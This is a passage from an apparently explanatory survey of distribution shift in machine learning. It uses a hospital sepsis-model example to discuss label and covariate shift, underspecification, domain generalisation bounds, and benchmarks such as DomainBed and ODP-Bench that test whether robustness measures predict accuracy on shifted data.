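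The flu example shows how the same unlabelled data can lead to two answers. Before the outbreak, 5% of the clinic's patients had flu, and 80% of patients with flu had a cough, compared with 10% of the others. A classifier that diagnosed flu in everyone with a cough had an error rate of 10.5%. Then the share of patients with a cough rose from 13.5% to 24%.

- Under label shift, a cough rate of 24% means that 20% of patients have flu, and the classifier's error rate is 12%.
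- Under covariate shift, the clinic sees more patients with a cough, but the chance of flu given a cough is still about 30%. This could happen if a neighbouring clinic started sending over its coughing patients. About 8% of patients then have flu, and the error rate is 17.8%.

No method can give the right answer in both cases. Garg and colleagues prove this for inputs drawn from two normal distributions, where the two error rates differ for every classifier. Once someone has chosen between the two assumptions, the calculation is simple. They reweight the old records by $Q(x)/P(x)$ under covariate shift and by $Q(y)/P(y)$ under label shift.

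Unlabelled data can rule out some worlds. A cough rate of 24% rules out a world without any shift, and a rate of 90% would rule out pure label shift, since only 80% of patients would cough even if everyone had flu. Records from the children's ward would show that the hospital is treating patients unlike any in its data, but not whether the lactate rule works for them. In the example with new diagnostic criteria, unlabelled data rule out neither world, because the inputs have the same distribution in both.

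The same limit applies to average thresholded confidence, the estimation method that Garg and colleagues introduce in the same paper. In their experiments it was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. But for the lactate model it would give the same estimate under the old and new criteria, because the inputs and the model's confidence don't change. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the method must fail on some shifts.

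### Equally accurate models that behave differently

The two-worlds argument considers one model under different possible futures. A related problem arises even if the future is fixed, because training could have produced a different model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models with about the same risk under $P$. Which model it returns may depend on details such as the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

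Suppose that in a set of bird photographs the bird's shape and the background always indicate the same label, and that this label is correct 95% of the time. One network learns to use the shape and another learns to use the background. Both are 95% accurate on held-out photographs. Swapping the backgrounds at random leaves the first network at 95% but drops the second to 50%. If a faulty camera instead blurs the birds until their shapes are useless, the reverse happens. An intrinsic measure might give the two networks different values, for instance because one cue has larger units, but that difference wouldn't show which cue will fail.

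D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a structural failure, where the most accurate model under $P$ has to use a spurious feature. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they considered cancerous, and their judgement may have drawn on information not in the image, so ignoring the ink would have reduced accuracy on the training distribution. In the bird example, a model can ignore the background without losing accuracy, but the training data lack the pictures that would separate the two cues.

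To look for underspecification in practice, they trained production-grade systems repeatedly and changed only arbitrary details such as the seed. The systems covered computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They then compared the trained models on stress tests, which examine behaviour that a random hold-out set doesn't:

- A stratified test compares accuracy across groups, such as patients in different wards.
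- A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as noisy images or readings from another instrument.
- A contrastive test changes one detail of a case and checks whether the prediction changes when it shouldn't.

In every application D'Amour and colleagues studied, models that did about equally well on held-out data differed on the stress tests. This spread between models, rather than the average loss of accuracy, is the evidence for underspecification. If ten copies of a network all fell from 95% to 80%, a structural problem would be the likelier explanation, whereas if they ended up anywhere between 65% and 93%, the training data had not determined the relevant behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues also found that requiring the desired behaviour need not reduce accuracy on the training distribution.

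The hospital could run such a comparison in December. Disagreement between copies of its sepsis model would be a useful warning, but agreement would be weaker evidence of safety, because every copy might learn the lactate rule and then fail under the new criteria.

### What each property needs from outside the data

Whoever designs a stress test has to decide which changes matter. The same is true of anyone who measures one of the four properties.

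| Property | What the evaluator must supply | How much the choice mattered in an earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional robustness | A distance, a radius and any limits on what may change | Worst-case accuracy under changes in test ordering was 16%, 50% or 69%, depending on the limits |
| Stability | A risk threshold and the permitted shifts | Model B has zero stability at a threshold of 0.20 and infinite stability at 0.21 |
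| Invariance | The environments and the quantity that has to stay the same | The IRM penalty favours $\hat Y=X_1$ over $\hat Y=X_2$, and the variance of risks favours $\hat Y=X_2$ |
| Flatness | A parametrisation and the size and shape of the neighbourhood | The Hessian trace is 4 or 200 for the same predictions |

The risk threshold is easier to defend than the radius or the permitted shifts, because the hospital can set it without predicting the future. However, estimating stability at high thresholds takes far more records. Past environments offer some help with choosing the radius. One proposal is to draw a Wasserstein ball around each source of data and guard only against distributions that lie in all the balls. But Li and colleagues, who prefer to learn a single ball with a kernel, point out that this proposal still requires knowing roughly how far each source is from the unseen distribution.

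The choices needed for flatness are different because they don't describe any shift in the data, except in special cases such as the miscalibrated analyser.

The four properties are therefore "intrinsic" only in a limited sense. Once the evaluator has made these choices, the properties can be calculated without data from the new distribution, but their values depend on those choices as well as on the model and its training records. A stricter definition would also require two models with identical predictions to get the same value. Worst-case risk, stability under a given set of shifts, and the invariance of a model's errors meet this requirement, but the Hessian trace doesn't.

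Evaluators can plot worst-case risk against the radius and let each reader choose a radius. The curve still depends on the choice of distance, and under KL divergence no finite radius includes the children's ward.

### How many environments are enough

Guarantees become possible again with assumptions about how environments arise. Some theories assume that the new environment is a mixture of the training ones, and others that it differs from them by a known transformation. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) assumes, as Li and colleagues do, that past and future environments are drawn independently from one distribution over environments. It also assumes that some model in the class being considered has an acceptable error rate in every environment.

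The simplest case is a single model, chosen in advance, that does badly in 10% of all possible years. The probability that it does well in ten randomly drawn years is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. It takes 29 years to bring this below 5%. A learner who picks from 1,000 such models needs 94 years by a similar calculation, because with more models it is more likely that at least one does well in every year by luck.

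Most model classes are infinite, so Dwork, Hu and Shao replace the number of models with the domain shattering dimension. Let $\tau$ be the highest acceptable error rate and $\Delta$ a margin. A set of environments is shattered if, for each of its subsets, some model in the class has an error rate below $\tau-\Delta$ in every environment of the subset and above $\tau$ in all others. The domain shattering dimension $s$ is the size of the largest shattered set. A model's good results in some environments of a shattered set do not show how it will do in the rest. For two wards to be shattered, the class must contain a model that does well in both, one that does well only in the first, one that does well only in the second, and one that does badly in both. If every model has nearly the same error rate in all wards, no two wards can be shattered, and $s$ is at most 1.

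Their learner picks the model with the lowest error rate in its worst training environment, which is also the aim of Group DRO. After $k$ environments, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the share of environments in which this model's error rate exceeds $\tau$ is at most of the order of

$$\frac{s\ln^2 k+\ln(1/\delta)}{k}.$$

For a slightly stricter error limit and a slightly larger family of environments, they prove that no learner can improve on this by more than a factor of $\ln^2 k$. They also show that $s$ is at most of the order of $d\ln(1/\Delta)$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. So for any fixed margin, a class that is learnable in a single environment is also learnable in this sense. This result covers general classifiers, whereas the environment requirement for IRM concerned linear features.

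Pooling the records would not give the same guarantee. One of their examples compares a model with a 30% error rate in every environment to a model with 0% error in half of the environments and 50% in the rest. ERM on the pooled data picks the second model because its average error is lower, at 25%, but only the first stays within a 30% limit in every environment.

The learner also needs of the order of $(d+\ln(k/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ records from each environment to estimate the error rates there to within $\varepsilon$. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, argues that the number needed per environment falls as environments are added, down to a fixed minimum. But the proof wrongly assumes that one shared model fits the training data at least as well as separate models fitted to each environment, when the reverse is true. If half the environments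 label every case by one rule and half by the opposite rule, a shared model is wrong about half the time, no matter how much data it has.

For the hospital, the assumption that years are independent draws is again the doubtful one. A national change in diagnostic criteria, for example, may happen once and then apply permanently. Even if the assumption holds, the guarantee concerns the share of years in which the model does badly, and next year may be one of them.

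### Guarantees for arbitrary new environments

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, drop the assumption about how environments arise. Their example is diagnostic tools that large hospitals develop and rural clinics use, with no guarantee that the patients are alike. Without the assumption, it is impossible to bound the error rate in the new environment, so they settle for comparing the learner with other models. They first discard every model whose error rate exceeds a limit $b$ in at least one training environment. The learner must then do about as well in the new environment as the worst of the models that remain.

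How useful this is depends on how much the remaining models differ. In the bird example, if $b$ is 10%, the network that uses shape and the network that uses background both remain, so the guarantee on pictures with swapped backgrounds is no better than an error rate of 50%. Training environments with some swapped backgrounds could have eliminated the background network, which would have strengthened the guarantee.

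Suppose some model in the class has an error rate of at most $a$ in each of $k$ training environments, where $a$ is less than $b$. Up to constants and logarithms, the total number of records a learner needs in the worst case is

$$\frac{b}{(b-a)^2}\;k\,\big(d+\ln(1/\delta)\big).$$

With $a=10\%$, lowering $b$ from 20% to 15% triples the requirement. The factor $k$ arises because a model may do well in every environment but one. The proof uses a class in which each unsuitable model fails in exactly one environment, so the learner has to collect many records from every environment.

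The requirement can be much smaller if the comparison also includes models that exceed $b$ in up to a fraction $\gamma$ of the environments. The formula then uses $1/\gamma$ instead of $k$. With 1,000 hospitals and $\gamma=5\%$, the factor falls from 1,000 to 20, because a learner can find any model that fails in more than 5% of the hospitals by sampling some of them at random. With ten years of records and $\gamma=10\%$, the factor stays at 10. The guarantee is weaker, since more models remain and the worst of them may do worse in the new environment.

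*Rural Readiness* also considers what happens if the learner gets some labelled cases from the new environment. In the worst case, these don't reduce the number of records needed from the old environments unless there are enough new cases to train a model on them alone. Training that model to an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ cases. Judging one finished model takes far fewer. With 400 randomly chosen, labelled patients from January, the standard error of the lactate model's error rate would be less than two percentage points, which is enough to tell 8% from 18%.

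## Do the measured properties predict performance on shifted data?

No measure can rank models correctly under every possible shift, but one might still do so under most of the shifts that occur in practice. Researchers can test this on datasets where they already have the later data:

1. Train many models on the earlier data, with different architectures, settings and random seeds.
2. Compute the measure for each model from the earlier data alone.
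3. Find each model's accuracy on the later data, or on environments left out of training.
4. Correlate the measure with that accuracy, or let the measure choose a model and see how far the choice falls short of the best one.

Suppose five models turn out to be 60%, 64%, 66%, 70% and 71% accurate on the later data. If we use a measure to choose a model and end up with the 70% one, we lose one percentage point compared with the best model, whereas a random choice loses 4.8 points on average.

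With so few models to compare, a measure can pick the right one by chance. On the satellite images, worst-case subpopulation performance identified the best of four networks, and on the health survey, stability identified the worst of three classifiers. Random guessing would identify the best network one time in four, the worst classifier one time in three, and both one time in twelve.

How well a property predicts accuracy on shifted data also depends on how much the models differ in accuracy. If their accuracies range from 30% to 95%, almost any sign of competent training will correlate with accuracy on shifted data. The hospital's task in December is harder, because it will probably be choosing between models that did about equally well on past patients.

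### Accuracy on the line

Every developer already has the accuracy on ordinary held-out data, so a new measure is useful only if it adds information beyond that accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on held-out data from the training distribution and on shifted data. For many shifts, the two accuracies lay close to a straight line when plotted against each other, so held-out accuracy alone was a good predictor of accuracy on the shifted data.

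The line appears when both axes use the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If a shift lowers every model's value by 0.5, a model with 84.1% accuracy on held-out data gets 69.1% on shifted data, and one with 97.7% gets 93.3%. The first loses 15 percentage points and the second about 4, although both lie on the same line.

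Miller and colleagues report that the line accounts for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on shifted data among 1,060 models tested on a new version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 98.4% among 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. Logistic regression and nearest-neighbour classifiers lay on the same line as deep networks. Training for longer or on more data moved a model along the line but did not raise it above the line.

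Where such a line exists, choosing the model with the best held-out accuracy is close to the best one can do. An intrinsic property can then help only by predicting how far a model will lie above or below the line. The gap between the two accuracies is a poor measure of this distance because, as Yu and colleagues point out in their survey, a heavy penalty on the parameters can narrow the gap just by making the model worse on the training distribution.

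The linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data does not always hold. Among networks with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from the training hospitals, accuracy on slides from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Averaging each network's results over ten training runs did not remove the spread. The relationship also failed for some artificial image corruptions, such as random noise. On the wildlife pictures, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch, so a developer comparing the two kinds would need to know both lines.

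Higher accuracy in training can even go with lower accuracy on shifted data. On the coloured digits, ERM was more accurate in training than the network that saw only grey images, but far less accurate in the test environment. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that such reversals also happen with real data. They note that in these cases, studies that choose models by held-out accuracy will necessarily miss the models that do best on shifted data, and so may never notice the reversal.

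*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels together with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy after a shift negative. Suppose a linear model fits some wrongly labelled records by giving 100 irrelevant features a weight of 0.05 each. If these features vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, their combined effect on the score has a standard deviation of only 0.05, which will hardly affect held-out accuracy. If a new instrument then raises each feature by 0.5, the score rises by 2.5. Further training that slightly improves the useful weights and enlarges these small ones could therefore raise held-out accuracy but lower accuracy after the shift.

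### DomainBed and the choice of settings

Many papers have reported that training for robustness or invariance beats ordinary training on unseen environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that part of this advantage came from unequal conditions, so they built DomainBed to compare the methods fairly (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). Its first version had nine training methods and seven image collections, including coloured and rotated digits. They tried 20 random settings for each combination of method and left-out environment, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

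Someone also has to choose among the 20 settings, and papers had often left out how they did it. DomainBed has three rules for this:

- Training-domain validation picks the setting with the best accuracy on held-out images from the training environments. It assumes that the new environment resembles the old ones.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation hides each training environment in turn, trains on the rest and picks the setting with the best average on the hidden ones. It assumes that old and new environments come from a common distribution over environments.
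- Oracle selection picks the setting with the best accuracy on held-out images from the test environment itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it for comparison and do not accept it as a valid way to benchmark methods.

The average accuracies on unseen environments were:

| Training | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
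| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD matching | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

MMD matching trains a network to give its features a similar distribution in every environment, as measured by maximum mean discrepancy. No method beat empirical risk minimisation (ERM) by more than one point under any selection rule. For most methods, changing the selection rule made a larger difference than switching between that method and ERM.

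The coloured digits account for much of that difference. IRM's accuracy on them was 51.8% with training-domain validation and 70.2% with the oracle. On the other six collections, IRM averaged 68.4% and 69.0% under these two rules, and ERM 69.5% and 70.7%. So IRM's small lead in the oracle column comes entirely from the dataset designed to demonstrate it. Its penalty can work there, but accuracy on the training environments is a poor guide to which settings make it work, because those settings stop the network from using colour, which is useful in training. Leave-one-domain-out validation does not help either. With one of the three environments held out for testing and another for validation, each network trains on a single environment, so IRM has no differences between environments to use.

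Results on medical data were similar. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization In Clinical Settings* compared eight methods on clinical time series and medical images. None significantly outperformed ERM on real medical images, but some did in a subset of the scenarios where the researchers had deliberately introduced confounding.

These benchmarks test training methods, so they are only indirect evidence about the properties. Group DRO could do badly because low worst-case risk on the training data doesn't carry over to new environments, or because the network fits every training image but never achieves low worst-case risk on fresh data. Separating the two explanations requires measuring the property in each trained model.

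### Twelve thousand ordinary networks

In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) trained about 12,000 networks with ERM on three of the DomainBed collections, with 100 random settings for each combination of training environments. They then measured the trained networks to look for quantities that would predict accuracy on unseen environments.

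Held-out accuracy was a good predictor of accuracy in new environments, but networks with the same held-out accuracy still differed considerably there. How much they differed depended on the environment. In one set of 100 networks trained on digits rotated by 30 to 75 degrees, accuracy varied much more on upright digits than on digits rotated by 15 degrees.

They first tested a well-known theory by Ben-David and colleagues. It bounds the error in a new environment by the sum of three terms: the held-out error in the old environment, a measure of how easily a classifier can distinguish the features of old and new inputs, and the error of the best single model for both environments. The bound was loose and its terms predicted little. Networks often did well on new inputs even though their features differed visibly from those of the old inputs. This can happen because a network can represent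 sketches and photographs of dogs quite differently and still classify both as dogs.

Several other quantities predicted accuracy relatively well:

- predictive entropy, which is low when a network puts nearly all its probability on one class;
- the norm of the Jacobian, which describes how strongly the outputs react to small changes in the input;
- measures based on the Fisher information matrix;
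- maximum mean discrepancy;
- a criterion based on blending pairs of inputs.

The measures based on Fisher information are the closest of these to flatness. But Vedantam and colleagues set aside half of the images from the new environment to compute such measures, without using their labels. A developer could compute entropy or the Jacobian on training images instead, but that would be a different measurement and might predict performance less well. The relation between inputs and labels was also largely the same in every environment, so the study doesn't show what happens under conditional shift.

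The most direct test of sharpness as a predictor is still the one by Andriushchenko and colleagues. They found that sharpness correlated poorly with accuracy and that sharper networks sometimes did better on shifted data.

### Selection rules built on the properties

Some researchers use these properties to choose between trained models or training settings. The simplest rule, which comes from distributional robustness, is to choose the model with the highest accuracy on its worst group of held-out cases. Under subpopulation shift, this can work far better than choosing by average accuracy, but it requires group labels. Yu and colleagues report in their survey that, in a benchmark of subpopulation shifts, choosing by accuracy on the worst class was also quite effective, and this needs no group labels.

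Suppose 90% of cases belong to one class and 10% to another. Model A is 98% accurate on the first class and 60% on the second, while model B is 94% and 88% accurate. A has the higher average accuracy, 94.2% against 93.4%, but B is more accurate on its worst class. B also has the higher average once the second class makes up more than an eighth of cases. Choosing the model with the best worst-class accuracy helps less if the neglected group is a small part of a class, because the class average can hide that group's errors.

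#### Variation of features

Ye and colleagues (2021) used a theory of OOD generalisation to derive a selection criterion that measures how much a model's learned features vary between environments. The coloured digits show how such a criterion can work. Within each class, the colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, a total variation distance of 0.10. The shapes within each class have the same distribution in both environments, so their distance is zero. The comparison must be made within each class because half of all images are red in both environments, so pooling the classes would hide the difference in colour.

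A network that follows colour is 85% accurate on average in the training environments, and one that follows shape is 75% accurate. A rule that subtracts $m$ points of accuracy for every 0.01 of variation between environments selects the shape network only when $m$ is greater than 1. The right $m$ depends on how much more the feature's match with the label will change in deployment. In the test environment colour matches the label in only 10% of images, a drop of 0.7 or 0.8 from the training environments. Nothing in the two training environments indicates that the variation will grow so much.

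#### Calibration in every environment

Wald and colleagues (2021) linked invariance to calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk of sepsis do have sepsis. If a model is calibrated in every environment, the probability of the label given the model's prediction is the same in all of them. This meets the second of the four requirements for invariance, with the prediction as the feature. The paper's criterion, Calibration Loss Over Environments (CLOvE), measures how far a model is from being calibrated in every environment.

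Checking calibration can reveal a failure that the practical IRM penalty misses. In the example with two binary features, the predictor $0.625X_1+0.331X_2$ had a penalty of zero in both training environments even though it used the unstable feature $X_2$. When $X_1$ is positive and $X_2$ negative, this predictor gives the positive label a probability of about 65%. The true probability is 50% in one training environment and 69% in the other, a mismatch that a calibration check could detect with enough records.

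Like the invariance penalties, this measure means little unless the model's accuracy is also known. A model that is calibrated on past data may lose its calibration later, as happened to the sepsis system that Kopanitsa followed.

#### Which of the two rules to use

A feature can pass the rule based on variation but fail the one based on calibration. In the flu example, 80% of flu patients have a cough, both before the outbreak and during it, so the rate of coughing within a class doesn't vary between the two periods. But the chance that a coughing patient has flu rises from about 30% to 67%, so a classifier that relies on the cough can't be calibrated in both periods.

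In the example with one cause, $X_1$, and one effect, $X_2$, the prediction $\hat Y=X_1$ is right on average in every environment, as calibration requires. But among patients with the same $Y$, the distribution of $X_1$ changes with the environment $e$, while that of $X_2$ does not. A rule that penalises this variation would therefore choose $X_2$, whose relation to the label may reverse.

Measuring variation within classes makes most sense when the label causes the inputs, and measuring calibration makes most sense when the inputs cause the label. Hospital records used to predict sepsis contain both kinds of input, since a high lactate level is partly a result of sepsis and age contributes to the risk of it.

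#### Moving averages of weights

Arpit and colleagues (2022) keep a running average of a network's weights during training, much as SWAD does. Yu and colleagues report that the averaged network had higher held-out accuracy than a single network, and that its held-out accuracy tracked accuracy on unseen environments more steadily. A developer can therefore use the averaged network's held-out accuracy to choose which checkpoint to keep.

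A network's accuracy on unfamiliar inputs can jump up or down from one training step to the next while its held-out accuracy barely moves. Averaging versions of the network from different steps smooths out these jumps, which makes held-out accuracy, the usual baseline, a better guide to accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. Averaging doesn't help with errors that every version shares, such as those caused by a reliance on colour.

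### Predictions from unlabelled test data

*ODP-Bench* tests how well models can be compared using data without known outcomes, such as the hospital's data on its new patients in January. For each shifted dataset, Yu and colleagues used ten methods to score a set of trained models (1,444 in all), then compared each method's ranking of the models with their ranking by true accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. They count a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation is above 0.7.

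One of the ten methods, neighbourhood invariance, makes altered copies of each test image and records the share of copies that get the most common prediction:

$$\mu(x)=\max_j\frac{\text{number of copies of } x \text{ that the model puts in class } j}{\text{number of copies of } x}.$$

If a model labels eight of ten altered copies of an image as a dog and the other two as a wolf, its score for that image is 0.8. The model's overall score is the average over all test images. Related work found that a model's accuracy correlates with how often its predictions stay the same when an image is rotated or its colour is removed. This kind of invariance concerns altered copies of one input, whereas invariant learning concerns relations that hold across environments. A developer could also compute the score on training images, without any test data, but it would then describe the model's behaviour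 only on inputs close to those images.

Finding the line described in *Accuracy on the Line* for a new shift requires labelled data from that shift. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) estimates the line without these labels by using agreement, the share of cases on which two networks make the same prediction. When networks' accuracies on the old and new data lie on a line, their agreement rates usually do too, and the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept. One can therefore fit a line to the agreement rates and use it to convert each network's held-out accuracy on the old data into a predicted accuracy on the new data.

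The table gives the rank correlations for these two methods and for average thresholded confidence on some of the datasets:

| Shifted data | Thresholded confidence | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificially corrupted photographs (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Objects in new surroundings (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Satellite images from later years (FMoW) | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
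| Wildlife pictures from new cameras (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 |

A score that correlates negatively with accuracy on shifted data is worse than no score, because anyone who follows it picks the poorer models. Neighbourhood invariance measures consistency, and a network can be consistently wrong. For example, a network that identifies waterbirds by the water behind them will give the same answer when someone crops or flips the picture.

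Yu and colleagues also ran five of the methods on one class at a time in PACS, to check whether spurious features cause the failures on small groups. Each class is a subpopulation too, but has no strong spurious feature. The average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79, which supports their explanation. Earlier papers often reported correlations above 0.95, but compared only networks of the same architecture.

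All ten methods use test inputs, so *ODP-Bench* doesn't directly measure how much a developer loses by having none. The datasets it shares with *Accuracy on the Line* allow a rough comparison. On the later satellite images, held-out accuracy puts models in nearly the right order, so unlabelled images add little to the ranking and are mainly useful for estimating how far accuracy will fall. On the tissue slides from the new hospital, held-out accuracy is a poor guide, and so are most methods that use the new slides, although two of the ten reached correlations of 0.75 and 0.80. The main thing the hospital lacks in December is therefore an estimate of the size of the drop. Unlabelled data seem least reliable for choosing between models where held-out accuracy also fails.

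### Leakage from pretraining and tuning

These studies assume that the test data are new to the model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, argue that this assumption is often false. Most networks in DomainBed start from weights trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and several test environments also consist of photographs.

To check for leakage, they compared two ways of adapting such a network. The first trains only the last layer, so it relies heavily on what the network learned from ImageNet. The second trains the whole network and makes more use of the training environments.

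| Test images | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| OfficeHome, average | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| OfficeHome, average, pretraining without labels | 43.4% | 57.3% |

The training environments contributed little or nothing beyond the last layer on photographs and household objects (OfficeHome), but a great deal on sketches, which look least like ImageNet. Pretraining on the ImageNet pictures without their labels reversed the result for OfficeHome. Another possible reason for the pattern, which Yu and colleagues also mention, is that training the whole network can damage good pretrained features. Either way, a high score on photographs is weak evidence of how well a method generalises from its training environments.

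They then compared ten training methods again, using pretraining without labels. On the two largest collections they also tested each network on two unseen environments at once. The averages over five image collections, for six of the methods, were:

| Training | Labelled pretraining | Unlabelled pretraining | Unlabelled pretraining, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.6% | 65.7% | 71.8% |
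| SWAD | 72.9% | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| CORAL | 70.9% | 67.8% | 71.9% |
| Fishr | 70.2% | 65.4% | 71.8% |
| IRM | 67.5% | 65.5% | 71.6% |
| Group DRO | 67.6% | 64.9% | 71.3% |

Fishr dropped from third place to eighth when the same kind of network started from unlabelled pretraining. With the vision transformer, a newer type of image network, the methods in second to ninth place were within 0.8 points of one another, so their order means little. SWAD came first every time. In the new comparisons, every method also had the longer training on DomainNet, the collection where SWAD previously had an advantage. SWAD's lead is therefore probably real, though it could come from lower variance instead of flatness.

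Tuning can also leak information about the test data. Even researchers who never choose settings by test accuracy may have narrowed the range of settings after seeing earlier results on the same data. Testing each model on several unseen environments reduces this problem. In one experiment, choosing settings by test accuracy gained 1.26 points when the test consisted of one environment, but only 0.72 points when the same settings had to be used for three. WhyShift, a benchmark of distribution shifts in tabular data, also found that information from the test distribution improves the choice of model.

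#### Models trained on web-scale data

When a model has been trained on a large part of the public internet, it is unclear what counts as a shift. Yu and colleagues note in their survey that a fall in accuracy may then reflect the distance between the test data and all of the model's training data, including the pretraining data. An intrinsic measure that uses only the fine-tuning data would leave out most of the data that shaped the model.

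In the satellite-image test of worst-case subpopulation performance, the winning network started from CLIP, whose training images may well include pictures like those in the later test set. The measure did pick the right network, but this possible overlap makes the test weaker evidence that the measure works on data unlike any the model was trained on. The overlap is not a drawback for someone who only wants the best classifier for those images.

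New test data solve the problem for a while. ObjectNet consists of new photographs of objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, and networks trained on ImageNet did much worse on them. But once such photographs are online, the next pretraining dataset may contain them.

Next year's patients can't be in any existing dataset, so the hospital could use them to run a clean test. In December it would record each candidate model's held-out accuracy and measured properties, then compare them with the model's performance over the following months. It would have to fix the radius, the risk threshold and the list of variables in advance, because adjusting them after the outcomes are known would be another form of tuning on the test data.
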